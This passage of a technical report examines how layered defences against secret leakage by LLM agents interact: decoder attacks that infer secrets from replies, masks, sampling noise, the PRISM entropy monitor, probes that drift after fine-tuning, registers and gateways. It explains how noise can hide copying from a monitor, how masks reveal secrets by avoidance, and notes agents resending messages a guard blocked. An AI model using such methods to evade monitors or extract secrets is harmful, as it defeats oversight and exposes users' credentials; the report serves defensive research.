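The decoders had trained only on replies written under the standard instruction, so they may have scored low on the one-line version because the secret left different traces, not fewer. That wouldn't explain why two of the decoders did better under the formal policy than under the instruction they had trained on. But each score comes from a single run with ten test secrets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every instruction.

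If the effect is real, a privacy instruction can weaken an output filter. Without the instruction, the model might state the number and the filter would catch it, but the instruction causes the number to affect the text in ways the filter can't detect.

Privacy training might do the same, but the closest evidence is indirect. It comes from the open model OLMo 3 32B Think, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Fairoze and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret remained after the decoder had read the output. This fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 after the last stage, so later versions leaked more. With no information about a two-digit number, the uncertainty is 6.64 bits, so if the OLMo figures use the same scale, even the base model leaked more than half of the information in the secret. However, these stages taught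 the model to follow instructions and reason, not to protect privacy, so any harm from privacy training is an inference.

The effect of privacy training probably depends on what it rewards. Lan's reward subtracts points whenever a restricted keyword appears, which could teach a model to avoid a value even where it would appear by coincidence. A model that met the target equation in *It Takes Two* would instead mention the number as often as expected by chance, giving the decoder no information. Fairoze and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what a defence needs, but they did not test a trained defence.

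The attack works only if the attacker knows which model the company uses and how long the secret is, and if the instructions single out a particular value. Collecting replies to train the decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and $5,000 for the most successful four-digit attack. That cost is low for an attacker with many targets, because one decoder can work against many users of the same model.

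### What a mask reveals

A hard mask that forbids the secret gives a suppression score of exactly 1. Suppose a model would otherwise choose evenly among $m$ possible values. The mask leaves $m-1$, so each number the model writes reveals

$$\log_2 \frac{m}{m-1} \text{ bits}$$

For a two-digit secret this is $\log_2(100/99)$, or about 0.0145 bits. A model with Claude Opus 4.6's suppression score of 0.63 would reveal about 0.004 bits through avoidance, so adding a mask would make this kind of leak almost four times as fast.

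An observer who simply crosses off each number as it appears will eventually have one left.

| Secret | Possible values | Bits revealed per value written | Average number of values until only the secret is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit number | 100 | 0.0145 | 510 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 0.00014 | 98,000 |
| Six-digit code | 1 million | 0.0000014 | 14 million |
| Random 128-bit key | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $4 \times 10^{-39}$ | $3 \times 10^{40}$ |

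These calculations make the mask look safer than it is, because models don't choose numbers evenly. If a model normally writes 47 one time in ten, a run of 50 numbers would lack a 47 by chance only about once in 200 attempts. A user who can choose what the model writes could also get it to count from 00 to 99, then look for the missing number.

For a long key, the risk depends on the shortest piece that triggers the mask. If the mask forbids every three-character piece of a key made of letters and digits, an attacker could test all of the roughly 238,000 possible pieces and join the forbidden ones together. With eight-character pieces, there are about 218 trillion possibilities.

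A mask therefore suits long random keys, provided it reacts only to fairly long pieces of them. It is a poor choice for PINs, birth dates and any fact with few possible values, such as a blood type. Keeping those values out of the model's context is safer.

### Noise that hides copying from a monitor

Uniform mixing raises entropy everywhere. If PRISM measures the distribution after the noise has gone in, the low entropy that signals copying may disappear.

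In this example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the copied token has a probability of 0.99, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. The table shows how uniform noise changes the normalised entropy and the chance of copying a secret intact.

| Noise | Probability of the copied token | Normalised entropy | 12-token key copied intact | 2-token secret copied intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
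| None | 0.99 | 0.015 | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 25% | 79% |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.31 | 3% | 55% |

Tapwal and colleagues say that PRISM intervenes when entropy falls below 0.254. With 25% noise, entropy stays above that level even while the model copies a key. With 10% noise, entropy is 0.14, which is below the threshold but already close to the 0.183 average for harmless outputs in their training data.

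PRISM combines entropy with other features, so noise wouldn't disable it completely. Leaking tasks had an average risk score of 0.68. Through the entropy feature alone, 25% noise would lower this to about 0.39, by a rough estimate from the published weight and the spread of the training data. At that score, PRISM would mask tokens instead of halting the agent. The divergence feature would also fall, lowering the score further, but the text-based features might still raise an alarm.

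For a 12-token key, the noise would make up for the weaker monitor, since the model would rarely copy the key correctly. For a short secret, adding noise could increase leaks. Suppose a monitor that relies only on entropy catches 80% of leaks without noise and none with 25% noise. An attempt to leak a two-token secret would succeed about 20% of the time with the monitor alone but 55% of the time with both layers, so adding the noise would almost triple the leak rate.

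Lowering the temperature causes the opposite error. For the four-token distribution used earlier to explain entropy, a temperature of 0.5 reduces normalised entropy from 0.43 to 0.08. A monitor that measured entropy after the temperature was applied would misclassify ordinary writing as copying.

The remedy is for the monitor to score the original distribution, before noise or a mask alters it. The serving software computes the original logits anyway, so it can pass them to the monitor first. This is especially useful with a hard mask, because the altered distribution may look uncertain once the mask has removed the key's next token. The original distribution still shows that the model was about to write the key.

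This doesn't remove the conflict entirely. A random token becomes part of the context, so the model's next prediction starts from a damaged copy of the key and may be less certain even before more noise is added. These results are all calculations, and Tapwal and colleagues did not test PRISM with an altered sampler.

Noise that targets particular tokens should interfere less with the monitor. Privacy-Aware Decoding adds little noise when the model is confident, so the monitor's reading would hardly change. DP-Fusion would hide the drop in entropy, but only by making the model very unlikely to output the key.

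### Monitors that no longer fit the model

Researchers have directly measured another conflict, this one between probes and privacy training. A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and privacy training produces a different version.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect personal information, harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models but not the probes, and recorded how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

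| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Tests with a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.99 | 7.9% |

A third of these tests involved quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It rarely harmed the probes; only 16 of the 768 large drops followed it. Fine-tuning must therefore have caused a large drop in at least 82% of the tests of privacy probes. Fine-tuning a model to remove personal information from text damaged those probes the most, and this is the training a company would most want to combine with a privacy monitor.

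These probes were meant to detect personal information in prompts, not improper disclosures, and they were initially the least accurate. But new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant information rather than erased it.

If so, a company may not need new labelled examples. It can run the same texts through both versions of the model and fit a formula that converts the new activations $a_{\text{new}}$ into approximations of the old ones:

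$$a_{\text{old}} \approx W a_{\text{new}} + c$$

The original probe then reads the converted activations. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test, although a probe needed to recover only half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training, and that the same kind of conversion restored them in all nine cases.

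A probe can also become unusable while its AUROC stays almost the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The update had shifted the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together, so the probe still ranked them correctly, but many more harmless prompts crossed the threshold.

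An increase of this size would be serious for an agent. In a conversation with 23 independent checks, raising the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 21% to 98%. Shire and Kim also found that safety-oriented fine-tuning disturbed the threshold more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did.

Converting the activations didn't reliably correct the false positive rate. One version left it at least 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. Running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold brought the rate back to its target in the first nine tests. A company may therefore need both repairs, one for the probe's ranking and one for its threshold.

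Fine-tuning might also weaken PRISM, though this is an inference. A shift in activations wouldn't affect it, because its two activation-based features received zero weight, but it depends on token probabilities, which fine-tuning changes. For example, privacy training may teach a model to refuse with a stock phrase such as "I can't share that password". The phrase is predictable and contains a word associated with credentials, so PRISM might treat the refusal as a leak and halt the agent.

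### What later agents read

A defence that changes the text also changes the input to every later agent and monitor. For example, PRISM turns a masked 12-token key into 12 placeholders. Tapwal and colleagues intend this to preserve the text's layout, but the placeholders also reveal roughly how long the secret is, which is information that the attack by Fairoze and colleagues requires. Revealing the length matters little for API keys, whose format is usually public.

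The placeholders could also set off the next monitor. An agent that quotes a row of identical placeholders is writing repetitive, predictable text, and PRISM gives positive weight to both repetition and low entropy. Another agent might see that a value is missing and read the file again, which would bring the key back into the context. Wen and colleagues saw agents respond similarly to a guard, resending messages it had blocked.

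PRISM keeps a record of how often the risk score has risen. If the software doesn't rewind that record when Adaptive Backtracking replaces a passage, PRISM may stop the agent because of deleted text. If a separate LLM writes the replacement, PRISM also has no probabilities for it from the original model.

These interactions are plausible, but the studies didn't measure them. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that their utility measure doesn't fully capture how well later agents work after masking. The closest evidence is that Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack, in which some layers altered the text that others received, performed unexpectedly poorly.

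### Predicting which defences clash

Researchers have studied such conflicts for longer in other kinds of machine learning. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for studying them, distinguishes two problems. One defence may stop another from working, as when noise hides copying from a monitor, or a defence against one risk may increase a different risk, as when an instruction not to state a secret makes it easier to infer. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) tests for the second problem in LLMs by checking whether defences for safety, fairness or privacy change the other two risks.

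To predict conflicts between defences without testing every pair, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a method called Def\Con. It consists of up to four questions about an earlier defence and a later one:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, it will probably undo the earlier one, and the two conflict. If it changes only particular records or outputs, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
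3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness that attackers also exploit? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict.

Watermarking illustrates the third and fourth questions. A developer can prove ownership of a model by training it to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a small white square. Attackers use the same trick to plant hidden behaviour, so defences that remove hidden behaviour can also remove the watermark. In one test on pictures of clothing, fine-tuning to remove hidden behaviour reduced the model's response rate to the watermark from 99.9% to 10.2%.

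Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule that treats two defences as compatible if they act at different stages and as conflicting if they act at the same one. On eight pairs from earlier research, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs) of 90%, compared with 40% for the simpler rule. However, the researchers had used earlier research to refine Def\Con.

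The better test is on 30 pairs that nobody had tried before. Def\Con predicted 27 correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 36% for the simple rule. It identified every compatible pair but missed three of the eight conflicts, which is the dangerous kind of error. The simple rule missed all eight, which shows that putting defences at different stages doesn't prevent conflicts. Adjusting the settings of one pair removed its conflict and raised Def\Con's score to 86%.

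Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences one pair at a time. The researchers found some sets of three that worked together, but left a full test for later. All the experiments used image classifiers, so the accuracy figures may not apply to LLM agents.

The four questions would miss some of the conflicts in this section if they were applied to defences against leaks. Def\Con calls it compatible to train a model for privacy and then attach an old probe, because the defences act at different stages and the training doesn't exploit a weakness. Duan's results show that the two often aren't compatible. Noise followed by an entropy monitor also passes, because both act after training and the monitor doesn't change the whole model. Def\Con checks whether a later defence undoes an earlier one, but in these cases the earlier defence removes the signal that the later one needs.

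One layer of a leak defence can weaken another by changing the signal it relies on. For example, an exact search of the output finds a secret only if it appears word for word. A mask that forbids the exact string can push the model towards a near copy, as Ippolito and colleagues found with memorised text, and the search would miss that copy.

Isolation and PRISM may conflict, though they otherwise look like a good pair. When the payment agent writes `PAYMENT_KEY` in a request, it copies a predictable string that contains a word associated with credentials. PRISM could flag this as a leak. If it masked the placeholder, the tool layer would have nothing to replace with the real key, and the payment request would fail. To prevent this, PRISM would need an exception for registered placeholders.

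## What a combined system would need

A system with several kinds of defence needs many small fixes like exempting placeholders from the monitor, and these fixes have to work together. No published study has run privacy training, a decoding control, a generation-time monitor and isolation in one system, so the design of a combined system has to be inferred from tests of its parts.

### From the settings file to the log

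Suppose `.env.production` contains the wrong database address, the payment key and, in a comment, an old database password, `blue-otter-42`. The company has registered the payment key as a secret but not the old password. The agent has to repair the service, test it by calling the payment provider, and post a summary in a public ticket.

1. **Choosing the model.** The company picks a model trained to respect privacy. Training reads nothing while the agent works. If it fails, the model copies secrets more often and the other layers have more to catch.
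2. **Opening the file.** Isolation software reads the file before the model does and replaces the payment key with `PAYMENT_KEY`. It misses the old password, which has no field name and consists mostly of ordinary words, so that password enters the context.
3. **Drafting the ticket.** At each token, the monitor reads the text so far and the original next-token distribution. If the model starts to copy the old password, the risk score should rise. PRISM's most heavily weighted feature looks for structured identifiers, which this password hardly resembles, so detection would depend mostly on the model's certainty. If the monitor fails, the password stays in the draft.
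4. **Picking the token.** A hard mask reads the register and forbids long pieces of the payment key. It matters only if isolation missed a copy of the key or the model had memorised it. If the mask fails, a search of the text can still find the key.
5. **Releasing the text.** Software holds back the last few tokens and searches them for registered secrets. If the search fails, the ticket goes out with the secret in it.
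6. **Calling the provider.** The agent writes `PAYMENT_KEY` in its request. A gateway reads the tool's name, the arguments and the destination, confirms that the provider may receive the key, and inserts the real value. If the list of recipients is wrong, the gateway itself sends the key to the wrong place.
7. **Reading the reply.** The provider may return an error message that quotes the key. Isolation software has to read this reply before the model does, or the key enters the context after all.
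8. **Saving notes and logs.** The search from step 5 runs again before anything reaches memory or a log. If it fails, the key stays in storage until the company finds it or cancels it.

Almost every step has a defence against leaking the payment key, but only the model's training and the monitor can stop the old password from reaching the ticket. The mask, the search and the gateway all compare text with the register, and the password isn't in it. A company that judged its protection by the number of layers would overestimate how well it protects secrets missing from the register.

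One partial remedy is to add a string to the register as soon as the monitor flags it. Every later step could then find it by exact search, including in the logs. A person would need to review these additions, since a false alarm could otherwise block an ordinary phrase throughout the system.

Layers can also crash. If the monitor stops responding, the company could block all output or let it through unchecked. A reasonable compromise for the payment agent would be to block messages to outsiders until the monitor recovers, but let the agent keep reading and editing files.

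### One register for every layer

The isolation software, the mask, the search and the gateway should share a single register. With separate lists, one layer might look for the new payment key while another still looked for the old one. Each entry would need:

- the placeholder that stands for the secret
- the type of secret, such as an API key or a PIN
- the people, tools and web addresses that may receive it
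- hashes of its fragments, for searching text
- the date on which it expires, and someone responsible for keeping the entry correct

The secret itself can stay in a vault that only the isolation software and the gateway can open.

The hashes need more protection than PRISM's audit gives them. A good graphics card can test 10 billion eight-character pieces a second, so it would get through all $62^8$ (about $2.2 \times 10^{14}$) combinations of letters and digits in about six hours. That single pass would recover every piece made only of letters and digits, for every secret in the register. Neighbouring pieces overlap by seven characters, so they would be easy to put back in order.

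The solution is a keyed hash. HMAC, a standard method, combines each piece $x$ with a secret key $k$:

$$h = \text{HMAC}(k, x)$$

Someone who steals the hashes but not $k$ can't test guesses against them, so the company has to store $k$ separately from the register. It should also limit how often anyone can submit text for checking, because an intruder could otherwise use the search to test guesses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also suggests keyed hashes for protecting identifiers in an agent's audit records.

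Searching for hashes works badly for short secrets because they can appear in a text by coincidence. A text containing 1,000 random four-digit numbers has about a 10% chance of including a given PIN.

Code outside the model has to enforce the list of recipients, because the model can fail to follow a rule that exists only as text. Developers often write security rules in the agent's instruction files, but in a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84% to 96% of those rules had no matching control in the software.

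### What hosted models expose

PRISM's full version and the decoding controls need the model's next-token distribution. The monitor should read that distribution before noise or a mask changes it. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can set this up, but companies that rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google mostly can't, according to documents and forum posts about the models available in 2026.

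| Model | Token probabilities | Caller's control over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable | No custom temperature or top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning off | Apparently available with reasoning off |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Request ignored | Temperature and top-p work, but the setting for individual tokens does not |
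| Gemini 3 series | Unavailable | Some models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k |

The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. With the other three models, a company would have to turn off reasoning to get the probabilities, which is a serious drawback for an agent that repairs software.

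Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and the `logit_bias` setting, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens and could serve as a simple mask. Most unsupported settings produce no error, so a company that tried to forbid tokens with `logit_bias` might not notice that the mask had no effect.

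In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why token probabilities had disappeared and was told that their absence from "3.X models" was intentional. That reply doesn't establish whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released on 13 October, provides them. According to a post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's migration guide also says that two of its smaller models ignore the usual sampling settings.

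Providers could support monitoring for copying without revealing the full distribution, because the chosen token's probability may be enough to detect it. If that probability is 0.99, PRISM's theorem limits the normalised entropy to about 0.015, whatever the other tokens' probabilities are. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that several GPT-5 models returned the chosen token's probability but often gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives.

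Until they do, a company that rents one of these models can still use isolation, a register, a gateway and a monitor that reads only text, but not most decoding controls. The text-only version of PRISM missed one leak in 19 in the small test described earlier, so monitoring can still be useful without the probabilities.

Hosted models also make recalibration harder, because the model can change while the company's code stays the same. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would automatically go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company needs to detect such changes and then retest its monitor on stored examples. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless outputs, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

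### Holding text back

When PRISM halts, the start of the key may already be in the output. A hold-back buffer prevents this by withholding the latest tokens from the reader until the monitor has checked the ones that follow. If the monitor raises an alarm, the software deletes everything in the buffer.

The buffer has to be longer than the delay before detection. In the earlier PRISM example, entropy crossed the alarm level about four tokens into the credential. An exact search for eight-character pieces would need a similar number of tokens, since keys of 12 to 24 characters correspond to about 8 to 12 tokens. A 10-token buffer would cover both delays. At 50 tokens a second, it would add a single 0.2-second wait at the start of the reply.

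A leaked diagnosis may be recognisable only at the end of a sentence, so the system would need to buffer its output. Holding back 25 tokens would delay the output by half a second, which most users would probably accept. Tool calls and messages between agents need no buffer, because the software can check each one when it is complete.

### When two layers disagree

The simplest rule is to stop whenever any layer objects, but every false alarm would then interrupt the agent. A better rule would depend on the reason for the objection:

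1. If the register forbids the recipient, the gateway blocks the message, even if an LLM judge considers it safe.
2. If a tool call contains a registered placeholder and the recipient may have the secret, the monitor ignores the placeholder but still checks the rest of the call.
3. If only the monitor objects, the software holds the text for review.

This puts fixed rules ahead of a model's judgement wherever the rules apply. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar compromise, in which a model extracts facts about a request and fixed rules determine the decision. An attacker could still mislead the model about the facts, so the gateway should read the destination from the tool call itself.

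The person reviewing a held message shouldn't see the secret unless they are allowed to, because it could leak through the review screen as well as through the logs.

### The software around the model

Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, focus on the *harness*, meaning all the code that runs between calls to the model. They argue that ordinary logs of prompts and tool calls miss many failures because those failures happen when the harness moves information. They identify eight kinds of transfer and propose a record and a check for each. The last column of the table below applies their list to the payment agent.

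| Transfer | What happens | How a secret could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A file or tool result enters the context | The model reads a key that nobody labelled |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions and memories | A key from an earlier session returns |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | The summary keeps the key but loses its label |
| Memory write | The agent saves text for later | The saved text includes the key |
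| Consolidation | The harness merges several memories | The limits on who may see them disappear |
| Action | The agent calls a tool | The call carries the key to an outsider |
| Rollback | The system returns to an earlier state | A trace of the key remains on the model's server |
| Delegation | The agent gives a task to another agent | The other agent receives the whole file |

Compaction, in which software condenses an agent's context, is a particular problem for long tasks. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. An instruction not to post passwords could be lost this way while the password stayed in the context. If the rule is in the register and the gateway enforces it, it still applies when the agent has lost the instruction.

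Labels can also be too broad. One mention of the payment key could restrict an entire summary, as it could an agent's context. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or keeping sensitive results outside the context in variables. A combined system could separate confidential and public text in the same way.

Rewinding the model after a leak may not remove the influence of the deleted text. To save time, the server running the model stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. In another cited study, calculations left over from deleted text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations solved the problem in every case. The tests didn't involve secrets, but a key might persist in the same way. The risk applies mainly to servers that preserve a session's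 state after aborting part of it.

Retries can also reuse an approval that was meant to apply only once. If a person allows the agent to send the payment key once, and the system then rolls back and retries, the agent may send it twice. The harness should count the uses of each approval and store the count where a rollback can't erase it.

Each audit log record in their design includes a hash of the previous one, so that later tampering is detectable. A record averages 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for 1,000 transfers. If an investigator needs the full text, it goes into encrypted or restricted storage so that the log doesn't become another source of leaks. The fixed checks had a median delay of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer.

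To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built a prototype and ran it on 120 normal task records and 120 with planted faults, such as a reused approval or an incomplete rollback.

| Records available | Faults detected | Normal runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
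| All transfers, fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These results show that the records contain enough information to find the planted faults. They are weaker evidence of performance in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the checks and planted the faults in the same eight transfers, and the competing logs lacked some of the necessary information. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing on live agents.

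None of the planted faults was a simple accidental disclosure, such as a password quoted in an answer. The audit would help the company find out how `blue-otter-42` reached the ticket, but without a label or a register entry for the password, it probably wouldn't have prevented the leak.

### Which layer for which secret

It would be wasteful to apply every defence equally to every secret. Some would also do harm, such as noise in a tool argument that has to be exact. The strengths and weaknesses of each approach suggest a division of labour:

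| Secret | Example | Main defence | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known value that the agent only has to use | API key in a settings file | Isolation | Exact search and recipient check |
| Value discovered during the task | Password in a comment or email | Monitor | Privacy training |
| Fact that the agent has to reason about | Patient's diagnosis | Privacy training | Recipient check and monitor |
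| Value with few possibilities | PIN or birth date | Isolation | Recipient check |
| Private text behind a public document | Medical reports behind a published summary | Noise with a guarantee | Removing names and numbers first |
| Value in the training data | Customer's phone number | Cleaning the data or private training | Monitor |

A monitor is most valuable for secrets that nobody has identified yet, because isolation can't protect them. If isolation handles the known secrets, the company could also adjust the monitor's threshold specifically for the unknown ones.

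When sharing a fact requires judgement, a list of allowed recipients only partly determines what an agent may send. A specialist may be allowed to see a patient's diagnosis but not need to know about the patient's divorce, even if both appear in the same note. Ordinary code can check the specialist's address, but a model has to decide which parts of the note are relevant.

Noise makes sense when the company needs a mathematical limit on what strangers can learn, especially if they can study the output for years. It would be of little use for the payment agent, which needs exact commands and keys.

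### What developers say they deploy

The controls in OpenAI's developer documents mostly act on an agent's requests and behaviour. They include:

- *Misalignment monitoring*, introduced with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it checks agents' work in supported requests and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. The checks run asynchronously, so a key could leave before one finishes.
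- *Automatic review*, introduced on 30 October for some agents. A model approves or denies supported tool and permission requests, based on the conversation's intent and the risk.
- *Sign-in by the application*, part of a browser tool introduced on 29 September. The customer's own software handles sign-in and website approvals, which could keep passwords out of the model's context.
- *Expiry dates for API keys*, introduced on 10 September. Administrators can set a maximum lifetime for new keys, which limits how long a leaked key remains useful.

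Automatic review is the closest of these to the gateway in step 6, because it can refuse a request before it is carried out. But it appears to take the conversation into account, which FlowSeal's checker has no access to. OpenAI gives no leak rates for any of these controls, and neither document describes a defence that monitors token probabilities for leaked secrets.

Companies that use hosted models can add their own layers. On the podcast SE Radio in 2026, Sathiesh Veera, an architect at AT&T, described a design with three sets of filters. The first cleans company data before any AI system can search it, for example by removing the column of card numbers from a table. The second limits what each agent can retrieve and filters the results. The third checks the model's input and the actions it requests from the agent. If the model requests every column of a payments table, this filter can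 check whether the task requires them all.

Veera presents this as a reference design, not as a description of AT&T's systems, and gives no measurements. Its emphasis on removing data early resembles isolation. Veera also notes that most filters at a company's exit gateway look for generally harmful content and aren't designed to recognise the company's own data.

### The missing experiment

The best way to find out whether the layers work together is to test every combination on the same tasks. Privacy training, a decoding control and a monitor can each be on or off, which gives $2^3 = 8$ conditions. Adding isolation would make 16.

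Testing every combination would reveal whether one layer weakens another. Let $L_0$ be the leak rate with no defences, $L_A$ and $L_B$ the rates with one layer each, and $L_{AB}$ the rate with both. If the two layers neither share weaknesses nor interfere,

$$L_{AB} = \frac{L_A L_B}{L_0}$$

Suppose 20% of tasks leak with no defence, 10% with training alone and 4% with a monitor alone. If the two defences work independently, 2% should leak when they are combined. If 3% leak instead, both defences may be missing the same leaks, or training may have made the monitor less accurate. To tell which, researchers could run the monitor on the same outputs and record its alarms without changing the text.

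Low leak rates require large samples. For two conditions with true leak rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tasks needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a leak rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% takes about 2,900 tasks per condition, or about 23,000 for all eight. Testing whether two layers interfere would take roughly twice as many tasks per condition for an effect of the same size, because it involves four uncertain leak rates instead of two.

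That experiment would be large but not unrealistic. Tapwal and colleagues tested ten set-ups on 2,000 tasks each, although most of their defences only filtered finished text. They saw no leaks with PRISM, and this result also shows why sample size matters. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no leaks in 2,000 independent tasks is $(1-p)^{2000}$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.15%, so the true rate could still be about 150 leaks per 100,000 tasks. The uncertainty is greater if many tasks are variations on the same few situations. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tasks without a leak.

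The experiment also needs many harmless tasks, including some that require the agent to send a key to the right recipient. Others should contain harmless text that resembles a secret. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that certificates and long configuration identifiers could trigger PRISM unnecessarily. Researchers should record how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many outputs the defences change, since one altered character can ruin a command. They should also check every channel, because a system could keep passwords out of its answers but still write them to its logs.

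Accidental leaks and attacks need separate tests. In the attack tests, the attackers should know the whole design, including the thresholds and the types of secret in the register, and be able to change tactics after each failure. They might persuade the agent to hide a key among predictable words, spread it over several messages, or save it for a later session. Even a small chance of a leak on each attempt adds up, so the results should show how the attackers' success increases with the number of attempts.
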